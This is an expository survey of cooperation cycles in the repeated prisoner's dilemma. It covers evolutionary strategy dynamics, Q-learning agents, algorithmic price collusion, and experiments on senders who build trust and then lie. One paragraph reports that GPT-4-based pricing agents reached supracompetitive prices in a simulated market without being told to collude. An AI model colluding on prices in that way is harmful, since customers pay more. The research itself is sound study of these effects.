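If the game is long enough, making mistakes rarer doesn't change this average, because the mistakes that end a vendetta also take longer to occur. Two unconditional cooperators earn almost 3 each. An unconditional cooperator who meets a tit-for-tat player also earns almost 3, because it never retaliates and so no vendetta starts. Always-cooperate therefore earns more than tit for tat from the start, and no longer needs drift or a complexity cost to replace it.

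Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, included such errors in a Moran process with 100 players and infinitely long games. They allowed the three strategies above and a fourth, anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what the other player did last. A single tit-for-tat mutant took over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance. The population still cycled, but it spent 61.9% of its time on always-defect. Tit for tat gains an advantage among defectors only when at least two players use it, whereas a single unconditional cooperator has an advantage among tit-for-tat players, as does a single defector among unconditional cooperators. Defection was the most durable stage of the cycle, whereas in the model without errors tit for tat could be the most durable.

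### Generous tit for tat

One remedy for vendettas is to forgive some defections. Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it also cooperates after a defection with some probability g. The right amount of generosity depends on the payoffs. Suppose a player defects once and then cooperates again. With probability g the other player forgives, and the defector earns 5 and then 3. Otherwise it earns 5 and then 0. Defecting once doesn't pay as long as

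5 + 3g ≤ 6, which gives g ≤ 1/3.

This assumes that the player values the next round as much as the current one. At g = 1/3, a mistaken defection leads on average to two more defections before a player forgives one and cooperation resumes. A permanent defector earns 5 in a third of rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.33 a round, which is less than the 3 that cooperators earn.

Generosity makes cooperation harder to establish, however, because a generous player keeps offering cooperation to defectors, who exploit it. In a long game with very few errors, generous tit for tat outperforms always-defect only if it makes up more than a third of the population, whereas plain tit for tat needs only a very small share. Plain tit for tat may have to drive out the defectors before generous tit for tat can replace it.

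Always-cooperate can also drift into a population playing generous tit for tat, because the two strategies behave differently only after a defection and score nearly the same if defections are rare. Defectors can then follow. They need fewer unconditional cooperators than they would against plain tit for tat, because they also score more against generous players. In a long game, defection becomes advantageous once always-cooperate exceeds a quarter of the population, compared with half when the others play plain tit for tat.

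Adding generous tit for tat to a population can greatly increase cooperation and keep it steady for long periods. Simulations of such populations also show deterministic chaos, with irregular swings instead of a repeating cycle, so a long calm period is little help in predicting when cooperation will next collapse.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a different remedy in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). A player who uses this strategy, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Two such players recover from a mistake in two rounds:

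1. One player defects by accident. It earns 5 and the other earns 0.
2. The player who earned 5 defects again, and the player who earned 0 switches to defection. Both earn 1.
3. Both switch back to cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift also stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 and the cooperator doesn't retaliate, so it keeps defecting until another mistake interrupts it. Unconditional cooperators then earn less than the players around them, and selection removes them. This protects cooperation here because it keeps the population from filling with players whom defectors could later exploit.

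Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to permanent defection. With the standard payoffs, it earns 1 when it defects against a defector, switches to cooperation, earns 0 and switches back. The defector alternates between 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is also what two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other if neither makes mistakes. Occasional errors are enough to give the defector the advantage. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, the defector would average only 2.5 and couldn't invade.

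Baek and his co-authors state the same condition for a game in which a player pays a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Always-defect can invade win-stay, lose-shift when c is more than half of b. Their model included all 16 deterministic strategies that respond to both players' last moves. In an example with a low cost, the population used win-stay, lose-shift 26.0% of the time and always-defect 10.9%. When the cost was above the critical level, it used win-stay, lose-shift 7.8% of the time and always-defect 26.6%.

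Tit for tat can help cooperation evolve even when selection doesn't favour tit for tat itself. Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, compared tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift with always-cooperate and always-defect in finite populations whose members sometimes make errors. Selection favoured always-defect when the benefit of cooperation was below a critical value and win-stay, lose-shift when it was above. Selection never favoured tit for tat, but its presence lowered the critical value.

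The order of moves also affects which strategies evolve. In the simulations of *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, players who move simultaneously tend to evolve something like win-stay, lose-shift, while players who take turns tend towards generous tit for tat or a similar strategy. Cooperation is more common when players move simultaneously. These patterns hold for games of at least about ten rounds.

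### Why every equilibrium has a way out

García and van Veelen (2018) argue in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that no strategy can end the cycle, provided that the game lasts long enough and mutation can produce any strategy. Their argument relies on indirect invasions, in which a harmless mutant spreads by drift and makes it possible for another to invade that could not have done so alone. For example, always-cooperate can spread by drift in a population of tit-for-tat players, which then allows always-defect to invade.

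The same thing can happen in reverse. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player. Among defectors, it defects in every round and earns exactly what they do, so it can spread by drift. Next comes a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds, whatever happens, and copies the other player from the third. Against suspicious tit for tat, it loses the first round and then enjoys nine rounds of cooperation, for a total of 27. Against always-defect it earns only 8, while the existing players all earn 10 from each other. If suspicious tit for tat has a share s, the newcomer gains when

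27s + 8(1 − s) > 10, which gives s > 2/19.

Invasions in both directions exploit responses that normal play never tests, namely whether cooperators would punish a defection and whether defectors would return a favour. Mutants that differ only in these untested responses earn the same as everyone else, so selection can't remove them. García and van Veelen had already proved that a path of this kind leads out of every Nash equilibrium of the game.

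They checked the theory with simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players. Each player was a small program that could have any number of internal states. Mutations could add or delete a state, change the move it prescribed, or redirect the program to another state. The populations started with everyone defecting, then cycled between defection and cooperation. The larger population cycled more smoothly because random fluctuations affected it less. Axelrod's own simulations of evolving strategies had already produced such cycles, but other early studies stopped after too few generations to show whether the cooperation they reported would collapse.

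A small penalty for complexity removes exact ties between strategies. According to *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012), always-defect is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the penalty is small enough, almost neutral mutants can still drift into the population, and some of the resulting paths lead out of full defection.

Errors pose a more serious challenge to the instability that García and van Veelen describe. When errors happen regularly, they trigger responses that would otherwise go unused, which reveals who retaliates. In a game with errors, win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable, at least among strategies of limited complexity and with suitable payoffs, while tit for tat is not. The instability is therefore strongest when players rarely make errors.

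### How the choice of strategies affects the result

The three-strategy model is easy to follow because it leaves out almost all other strategies. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) argue that this restriction favours cooperation, since two of the three strategies cooperate with their own kind and only one defects. If payoffs barely affected reproduction, the population would spend about a third of its time on each strategy and so cooperate about two-thirds of the time, even without any real advantage over defection. They therefore consider the 2005 model a good illustration of cycles but a problematic explanation of how cooperation evolves.

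García and Traulsen's remedy is to include every strategy that uses the same information. A player who sees only the other's last move needs a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. With two options for each, there are eight deterministic strategies. When they compared this full set with the original three strategies, they found that cooperation based on reciprocity still evolves, but that using only the three leads to a modest but noticeable overestimate of cooperation.

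A strategy that cooperates once and then always defects can become about as common as always-defect. Modellers would normally discard it, but it is the closest thing to deception in these populations, because its first move could mislead a partner who then expected more cooperation. The partners here follow fixed rules and form no such expectations.

Including every possible strategy soon becomes impractical, since there are 2⁷⁰ strategies that remember three rounds, as those in Axelrod's simulations did. García and Traulsen accept small models, but they want modellers to check the results against an unbiased set of strategies. By that standard, the existence of the cycle is better supported than any figure for how long populations spend in each stage. The cycle appears in models with three strategies, with four and with no fixed limit, but the most common strategy changes with the errors,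 the payoffs and the strategies included.

### Mutation and forgetting

If no strategy can stop the cycle, the supply of new strategies may matter more than their sophistication, as García and van Veelen suggest. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) supports this view. When players remember one round and mutations are rare, high levels of cooperation evolve only if the benefit of cooperating is more than twice its cost, the same threshold above which win-stay, lose-shift can resist defectors. With intermediate mutation rates, a benefit only slightly above the cost is enough. The constant variety prevents defectors from forming a stable majority. Mutation can also preserve strategies that would otherwise disappear during long periods of cooperation, and the resulting mix makes communities of cooperators more resilient than uniform ones.

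The cycle can also occur between just two players. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), two fixed players use running totals like those in the inspection game to learn which of the three strategies to use. Forgetting has much the same effect as mutation. Players with nearly perfect memories end up close to always-defect, while players who gradually discount old results can settle near a mixture of tit for tat and always-cooperate. If they forget too quickly, they choose almost at random.

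These learners would spiral into a stable mixture if they knew each other's probabilities exactly. When they estimate those probabilities from a small sample of choices, sampling errors keep pushing them away from the mixture, and they cycle between cooperation and defection indefinitely. The size of the swings is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so collecting four times as many observations before each update halves the swings. In the simulations, the average over time again lay near tit for tat.

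## Reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma and in price competition

Two agents that learn from experience can go through the same cycles as a population, even though neither is ever replaced. The two players in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* keep a running score for each of their three strategies, always-defect, always-cooperate and tit for tat, and update it as follows:

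new score = (1 − λ) × old score + what the strategy would have earned against the opponent's latest choice

Players use higher-scoring strategies more often. The rate λ sets how fast they forget past results. At λ = 0.01, a result loses half its weight after about 69 updates.

Slow forgetting leaves the players close to always-defect, while moderate forgetting can lead them to a cooperative mixture. At rates between these, always-defect is still stable, but there is also a lasting cycle, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. The mixture probably lasts because no score can fall far behind the others, so both players keep using tit for tat some of the time and continue to retaliate against defection. In the equations, forgetting has the same form as the entropy bonus that damped the cycle in the inspection game.

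Sampling errors keep the players cycling even where the mixture is stable. If the opponent uses tit for tat half the time, an estimate from 10 observations is typically off by 16 percentage points, which changes the player's scores and therefore its own mix of strategies. Without further errors, the players would circle back to the stable mixture in ever smaller swings, but the next few observations bring a new error before the swings have died down. Averaging can hide these cycles, as it did over 100 simulated runs, where the cycles were out of step and cancelled out, so the average followed the smooth path of error-free learning.

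These players don't exchange messages, and neither do the reinforcement learners that researchers have tested in the same game and in simulated markets. They defect, sometimes by accident, but they don't lie or break promises.

### How two Q-learners unsettle each other

The players above know what every strategy would have earned, including those they didn't use. A reinforcement learner usually sees only the payoff of the action it took. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is one of the simplest methods for learning from such limited feedback. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state is usually the pair of moves from the last round. After earning a payoff r and reaching a new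 state s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random to find out whether something else works better.

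Suppose that agents A and B have both learned win-stay, lose-shift, with δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. Cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each. After a one-sided defection, both defect once and then return to cooperation, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Defecting after mutual cooperation is therefore worth 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2. B's table contains that figure, but A's contains 29.7, a slight overestimate from earlier in its training. A round in which A explores then goes like this:

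1. Both agents cooperated in the last round, and both tables favour cooperating again.
2. A explores and happens to defect, while B cooperates. A earns 4 and B earns 0.
3. Each agent looks up the best value in the new state, 28, discounts it to 25.2 and adds its payoff. The new estimate is 29.2 for A and 25.2 for B.
4. Each moves the entry it used a tenth of the way to the new estimate. A's value for defecting falls from 29.7 to 29.65, and B's value for cooperating falls from 30 to 29.52.

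In the next round both defect. B cannot tell A's experiment from a deliberate defection, so it retaliates in the same way. They cooperate again in the round after that, but the values in B's table have changed. The table below shows what happens if A explores again at the next opportunity. It lists the values each agent gives to cooperating and defecting after mutual cooperation. In the rounds it leaves out, the agents return to cooperating.

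| Round | Event after mutual cooperation | A: cooperate, defect | B: cooperate, defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 30.00, 29.70 | 30.00, 29.20 |
| 1 | A explores and defects | 30.00, 29.65 | 29.52, 29.20 |
| 4 | A explores and defects | 30.00, 29.61 | 29.09, 29.20 |
| 7 | B defects by choice | 29.52, 29.61 | 29.09, 29.20 |
| 10 | Both defect by choice | 29.52, 29.44 | 29.09, 29.06 |

After round 4, B values defecting more than cooperating, and three rounds later it exploits A. That makes A prefer defecting too. When both defect in round 10, they get only 1 each, which lowers the value of defecting enough for both to return to cooperation. Two random moves were enough to start this oscillation in the learned policies. B's preference for cooperating has now shrunk from 0.8 to about 0.02, so one more exploratory defection would reverse it. B's value for cooperating also recovers slowly.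 It fell by 0.48 in round 1, and a cooperative round immediately afterwards would have restored only about 0.005.

### Agents without memory

Retaliation requires a policy that depends on what the other agent did. An agent that doesn't remember the last round has only one state, so its table contains two numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Apart from exploration, it repeats the action with the higher number until the other number becomes higher. A defection by the other agent almost never changes its next move. Defecting against it therefore brings an immediate gain and no immediate punishment.

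*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier results on a smoothed version of such learners. These learners have no equilibrium in which they value cooperating more than defecting. With some payoffs and exploration rates, they can settle where they value both actions equally and cooperate part of the time, but no threat of punishment supports this cooperation.

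Agents without memory can still cooperate for long periods. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) describes how they typically alternate between phases of high and low values. While the values are high, joint cooperation raises them further, until the agents fall out of sync and one or both defect for a disorganised spell. That spell lowers both agents' values but also brings the agents back into sync, so they can return to joint cooperation. If the spell lasts too long, they fall into what Compte calls a Q-trap, where they mostly defect.

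Leaving the trap is hard because both agents have to try cooperation at the same time. An agent that tries it alone earns 0 and learns not to cooperate. If each agent explores in 10% of rounds, and picks either action with equal probability when it does, it cooperates in 5% of rounds. An agent then tries cooperation alone 19 times for every time that both try it. Random variation in payoffs makes the trap harder to leave, especially if it affects each agent separately.

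Compte shows that an agent can benefit from a built-in bias towards cooperation, because the bias makes the trap less likely and shorter. But if the bias were so strong that the agent always cooperated, an ordinary Q-learner would discover through exploration that it could defect without consequences.

### A path from defection to cooperation

The main result that Bertrand and colleagues prove concerns agents with one round of memory.

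 They study self-play, in which the two agents share a single Q-table, and prove that such agents can move from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift. The proof needs several conditions:

- The discount factor must exceed (T − R)/(R − P), where T is the temptation payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. With a temptation payoff of 4, the threshold is 1/2. With the standard 5 it is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed, so the theorem doesn't cover the standard game.
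- The initial values must be optimistic within certain limits. At δ = 0.9 and a temptation payoff of 4, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 10 and about 19.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation between about 19.5 and 30.
- The learning rate and the exploration rate must be small.

Without exploration, the agents move from defection to cooperation in three phases. At first both defect every round, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Once it drops below the optimistic value of cooperating, which the agents have not yet tested, they start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This gives an average reward of only 2 a round, and the value of defecting after mutual cooperation also falls below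 the value of cooperating. From then on they cooperate steadily.

Agents that explore reach a cooperative policy with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if both rates are small enough. The theorem counts the alternating policy of the second phase as cooperative, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In experiments with δ = 0.6, the agents never learned to cooperate when they explored 20% of the time. Agents that used a small neural network instead of a table also went from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift, after about 6,000 iterations.

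The proof relies on the agents sharing a table, which rules out the kind of mismatch that ended cooperation between A and B. According to Bertrand and colleagues, agents with separate tables in earlier simulations alternated between several strategies, although they played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

Such learners cannot settle on tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, the victim does better by ignoring it, which restores cooperation immediately, than by retaliating, which starts a cycle of alternating defections. A Q-learner therefore learns to stop retaliating.

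### Learned punishment in a simulated market

Sellers face a similar dilemma when they set prices. They earn more if all of them charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. Economists call cooperation between sellers collusion, and customers pay more because of it. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers may just not have learned yet that undercutting is profitable. Economists therefore look for a pattern of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

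Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern among Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms with unit costs of 1 set prices simultaneously, choosing from 15 levels that ran from slightly below the competitive price (about 1.47) to slightly above the monopoly price (about 1.9). Each firm remembered both prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. Exploration started at 100% and gradually fell toward zero, and a session ended when neither firm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

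They measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% the monopoly level. Average profits were between 70% and 90% in all the settings they tried, and 85% in the one they examined most closely. To find out what kept prices high, they took pairs of trained firms and forced one to cut its price for one period. The other firm then cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other firm dropped its price by about 13%, to 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The firm that had been forced to cut also kept its price low in the next period, as though it had learned to expect a price war. Prices then rose back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. The punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

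Two controls suggest that the threat of punishment mattered. Firms without memory, which couldn't retaliate, earned only slightly more than the competitive level. Less patient firms also competed harder, and at a discount factor of 0.35 profits fell to 16%. Up to 12 points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available level.

Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, because the firms explore during training. Any firm that explores will eventually undercut by accident, and under grim trigger both firms would then keep prices low until they happened to try higher prices at the same time. Only policies that return to high prices after a punishment could last through training.

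Firms sometimes have to infer what a rival has done. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, Q-learners still learned to collude with less reliable information, but a fall in demand could set off a price war even when no rival had cut its price.

### Price cycles

In the closely examined case, prices were constant in 64% of sessions, alternated between two sets of prices in 24%, and followed longer cycles in 12%. The firms' policies had already stopped changing, so only their moves were oscillating, and they would continue to oscillate with learning turned off. The longer cycles look more like failed coordination than a clever agreement, because both firms were playing a best response in only 2.5% of them, compared with 67% of the sessions with constant prices.

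Cycles are much more common when firms take turns setting prices. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms that sold identical products and set prices in turn, each responding to the other's current price. The cheaper firm won all the customers. The discount factor was again 0.95, the learning rate was 0.3, and each of 1,000 runs lasted 500,000 periods.

With seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, 667 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, 241 of them at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one firm to undercut in those 241 runs, a price war followed, and the firm lost more than it had gained by undercutting. After a few periods, prices jumped back to the monopoly level.

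With 25 possible prices, almost no runs reached an equilibrium. The firms undercut each other in small steps until the price was very low, then one firm raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, and petrol prices in some cities follow a similar pattern. Within each run, one firm made all the costly increases, while the other waited and earned about half the monopoly profit or more. Average profits still stayed above the competitive level.

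Smaller price steps probably encourage cycles by making undercutting more profitable. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each firm earns 0.125 a period. A firm that undercuts by 1/6 earns 0.222, and one that undercuts by 1/24 earns 0.248, nearly the whole monopoly profit. More prices also mean more table entries to learn.

Siegieda (2026) reran Klein's simulations with different amounts of memory and sorted the results by price pattern. Some runs settled at the monopoly price, others settled at another fixed price, and the rest cycled around a similar average, so average prices alone would not have shown the difference.

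### What the settings do

A high learning rate makes an agent react strongly to single events. In the example with A and B, two exploratory defections were enough to change B's policy at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.01 it would take about 19 in quick succession. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents which learn slowly and look far ahead sustain win-stay, lose-shift. Otherwise they become tolerant of defection, and eventually both always defect. At very low rates, agents may not learn enough in the time available, and Klein's firms did best at intermediate rates.

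Agents must explore to discover that cooperation or punishment benefits them, but each agent's exploration makes the other's results less reliable. The firms in Calvano and colleagues' study stopped changing their policies only when exploration had almost ended, though their prices had started to rise much earlier. Compte shows that when agents keep exploring, more exploration can make it easier both to leave a period of mutual defection and to fall back into one. Ding and colleagues likewise found no consistent effect of exploration.

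Initial values are decisive when agents explore little. In the self-play experiments, agents whose initial values fell outside the required limits failed to learn win-stay, lose-shift. Initial values matter much less in the pricing simulations, because early exploration overwrites them. In the case examined closely, the initial value made up only about 3% of a typical entry by the end of training, and Klein found that his results were not sensitive to it.

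A larger temptation payoff can make a given punishment too weak. If A and B played with the standard temptation payoff of 5, defecting after mutual cooperation would be worth 5 + 25.2 = 30.2, more than the 30 for cooperating, and win-stay, lose-shift would break down even if neither agent explored. Changes in payoffs need not destabilise prices if agents can observe them. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) found that patient Q-learners that observed the state of demand charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak.

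### Objections to the pricing results

With average settings, Calvano's simulated firms needed about 850,000 periods of training, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm's objective, and that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. Klein replies that firms could train their algorithms in a simulated market first, or use methods that learn faster than a table updated one entry at a time. Training in a simulated market works only if the simulated rival behaves enough like the real one.

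Another objection is that high prices can come from poor learning. An early study of Q-learners that chose quantities instead of prices found that they restricted output even more when they had no memory and so could not punish anyone. Firms that experiment at the same time can also fail to learn that undercutting is profitable, because they never see what happens when only one of them lowers its price. Forcing a price cut and watching the response can distinguish these cases from collusion. In both Calvano's and Klein's simulations, the firms responded as colluding firms would in most of the runs tested.

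Evidence from real markets is limited. Klein cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which found that margins rose by 28% on average when two competing stations both adopted algorithmic pricing. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with the algorithms learning to coordinate. But the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing behaviour and could not see how the algorithms worked.

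Pricing agents built on language models don't need long training to reach high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated market, without instructions to collude. Concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices rose.

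## Senders who build trust and then lie

When one player depends on another for information, a true report can make the receiver more willing to believe a later lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender with unknown motives. The sender becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile sender therefore has a reason to tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to justify losing the receiver's trust. Sobel describes lying at that point as cashing in on a reputation.

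The early reports in such a scheme are true, but they create a false expectation that the sender later gains from. How much a true report helps a deceiver depends on what the receiver concludes from it.

### What a true report is worth

Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender always tells the truth. Otherwise the sender is an opponent who, the receiver assumes, lies at random half the time. A truthful sender is certain to send a true report and an opponent does so with probability 1/2. By Bayes' rule, one true report raises the probability that the sender is truthful to

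0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

Three more true reports raise the probability that the sender is truthful to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. The receiver gave the first report a 40% chance of being false, but gives the fifth only a 10% chance. A single lie would reduce the probability that the sender is truthful to zero, and later true reports could not raise it again.

The update also depends on how likely the receiver thinks an opponent was to have lied by now. If the receiver expected every opponent to start with four true reports, it would learn nothing from them and the probability would stay at 20%. A patient opponent can therefore build trust only if the receiver thinks other opponents would lie sooner.

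### An experiment with one period that counts more

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested whether people build trust and then lie, and whether others believe the lie. In each of the game's twenty periods, the sender sees whether a randomly drawn state is 0 or 1 and reports it, truthfully or not. The receiver picks any number from 0 to 1 and then learns the true state. The receiver loses points in proportion to the square of the distance between that number and the state, and a human sender gains what the receiver loses. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

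The receiver's doubt is the distance between its number and the sender's report. A doubt of 0 means the receiver fully believes the report, and 0.5 means it ignores the report. A receiver earns the most on average when its doubt equals the probability that the report is false.

Each session had ten receivers, eight human senders and two machine senders that always told the truth. Receivers knew these proportions but didn't know that human senders profited from their mistakes. Each human sender had to tell 9, 10 or 11 lies over the twenty periods, because Ettinger and Jehiel wanted to study when people lie, not whether they mind lying. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. The six standard sessions produced 300 pairings.

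Against a receiver who updates as in the example above, waiting for the fifth period pays well. With payoffs in points, as in the laboratory, the first five periods go as follows:

- A sender who lies immediately gets 36 points, and then 25 in each of the next three periods because the receiver ignores the reports. The fifth period brings 5 × 25 = 125, for a total of 236.
- A sender who waits gets only 36 points from the first four periods together. The receiver's doubt is then down to 0.1, so a lie in the fifth period brings 5 × 81 = 405, for a total of 441.

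If all periods counted equally, a sender would earn 117 points by waiting to lie and 136 by lying immediately. Waiting becomes the better choice only when the fifth period counts about a third more than the others.

In 27.5% of their games, human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth. This earned them an average of 362 points over the first five periods, compared with 297 for senders who lied earlier.

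Receivers doubted reports much more after seeing a lie, but they did not adjust for the importance of the fifth period. Once they had seen a lie, their average doubt was 0.485, close to the 0.5 that makes sense against a known opponent. If they had seen only true reports, their average doubt fell from 0.32 in the first period to just over 0.28 in the fifth. By then, a little over half of the senders with a clean record were humans about to lie, so the best level of doubt was about 0.52.

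The average combines two kinds of receivers. Of those who had seen four true reports, 59% became steadily more trusting through the fifth period. Another 24% became more trusting at first but turned wary in the fifth. The trusting group averaged 627 points over the first five periods, fewer than the 675 they would have earned by ignoring every report. The wary group averaged 701.

### Why standard equilibrium fails to predict this

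The standard prediction for such games is a sequential equilibrium, in which everyone plays a best response at every point in the game and updates by Bayes' rule with a correct understanding of how the others play. In such an equilibrium, human senders cannot all wait until the fifth period to lie. Receivers would expect the lie, so their doubt in that period would be 0.8 and the lie would earn only 20 points. A sender who lied in the first period instead would face no doubt and earn 300 points over the five periods.

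Senders therefore spread out their first lies. Among those who have not yet lied, the probability of lying is about 48% in the first period, 45% in the second, 37% in the third and 18% in the fourth. The remaining 15% or so of human senders all lie in the fifth. This share can't exceed 25%, however much the fifth period counts. If it did, these deceivers would outnumber the machines, so receivers should believe the opposite of what they hear, and the deceivers would do better to tell the truth.

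The observed 27.5% is above this limit. In equilibrium, all the tactics that senders use must earn the same on average, but waiting earned 65 points more. Ettinger and Jehiel ran several variants, and the equilibrium predicted behavior poorly in most of them. The table shows the share of human senders who waited until the fifth period to lie. The predictions ignore the quota of lies, and accounting for it would lower the standard figure to 13%.

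| Variant | Equilibrium prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 15% | 27.5% |
| One machine in ten senders instead of two | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| No quota of lies | 15% | 28% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 15% | 21% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 15% | 5% |

The prediction is close in the third row. But the equilibrium implies that giving the fifth period more weight should make waiting more common than in the standard game, and waiting became less common.

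Ettinger and Jehiel propose that most people reason more coarsely, and they model this with the analogy-based sequential equilibrium. A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes the same rate in every period. The receiver in the worked example is coarse, and their doubt keeps falling when it should rise. A coarse sender doesn't see how reports affect trust, and lies at random. Rational players understand this, so rational senders wait until the fifth period to lie, and rational receivers become wary then.

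If a quarter of the players are rational, a quarter of senders wait deliberately and 1 in 32 of the others produces the same sequence by chance, for a total of 27.3%. Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players to fit this figure, so the match is weak evidence. The receivers are a better test. A quarter of them were predicted to become wary, and 24% did. The wary receivers were predicted to earn 80 points more than the trusting ones, and they earned 74 more.

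In some sessions, receivers also estimated how likely it was that they faced a machine. The trusting group's estimate changed no more after a true report in the fifth period than after one in the fourth. The wary group's estimate jumped after a true fifth report, which suggests that they had expected a human to lie then and weren't just being careful because more was at stake.

In sessions where the game ended after the fifth period, human senders behaved much as if they were tossing a coin each time. Neither theory explains this, and Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that they have no good explanation.

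Experience made receivers harder to deceive. Among receivers whose sender had been truthful so far, 36% of those who had been deceived this way in an earlier game became wary in the fifth period, compared with 18% of the others. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, senders who waited to lie earned 386 points in the first two games, against 278 for other tactics, but 285 against 298 in the last three. Ettinger and Jehiel expect this kind of deception to persist outside the laboratory because inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones.

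### How a short record turns one lie into a cycle

In the experiment, a lie ended trust for the rest of the game because the receiver remembered it. If receivers forget, or if new ones arrive and can see only recent events, a sender can regain trust and lie again.

Suppose a trusted sender earns 1 a round by telling the truth and 4 by lying, while a sender whom nobody trusts earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Receivers see the last K rounds and trust anyone whose record contains no lie. Telling the truth forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A sender who lies whenever the record is clean earns 4, goes through K rounds of distrust while telling the truth, and then lies again. This is worth

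4/(1 − 0.9ᴷ⁺¹).

With a record of three rounds, that comes to about 11.6, so the sender lies every fourth round. With a record of four rounds, it comes to about 9.8, and the sender does better by staying honest. A longer record works like a longer punishment, and less patient senders need a longer record to stay honest. At a discount factor of 0.8, receivers would have to see seven rounds.

The sender's moves oscillate between honesty and deception while its policy stays the same. This requires very naive receivers. With a three-round record, they trust the sender in one round out of four, and the sender lies every time they do.

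### When receivers see the next lie coming

In *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) analyze a market in which newcomers see only the last few periods and everyone reasons correctly. Trust still returns after a betrayal, but gradually. A receiver who sees an old lie in the record knows that the sender is an opportunist, but also that the lie will soon disappear from view, which gives the sender a reason to behave until then. The closer the sender is to a clean record, the more it would lose by lying, so receivers can safely trust it a little more each round. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. The informed receivers profit from the rising trust and add to it, while the losses fall on later arrivals who can no longer see the lie.

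Trust can also recover when nobody forgets anything, provided that the sender might have changed. In *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006), households decide each period whether to produce goods, and a government then either taxes them at a low rate or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always chooses the low tax, while an opportunistic one can choose either. The government occasionally changes type without households noticing. An opportunistic government that taxes lightly to gain trust and then confiscates deceives households by its actions, although it makes no announcements and so tells no lies.

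Phelan studies equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the government's current reputation, meaning the probability that it is trustworthy. There is only one, and it involves an unpredictable government for some time after each betrayal. Neither of the simpler possibilities can last:

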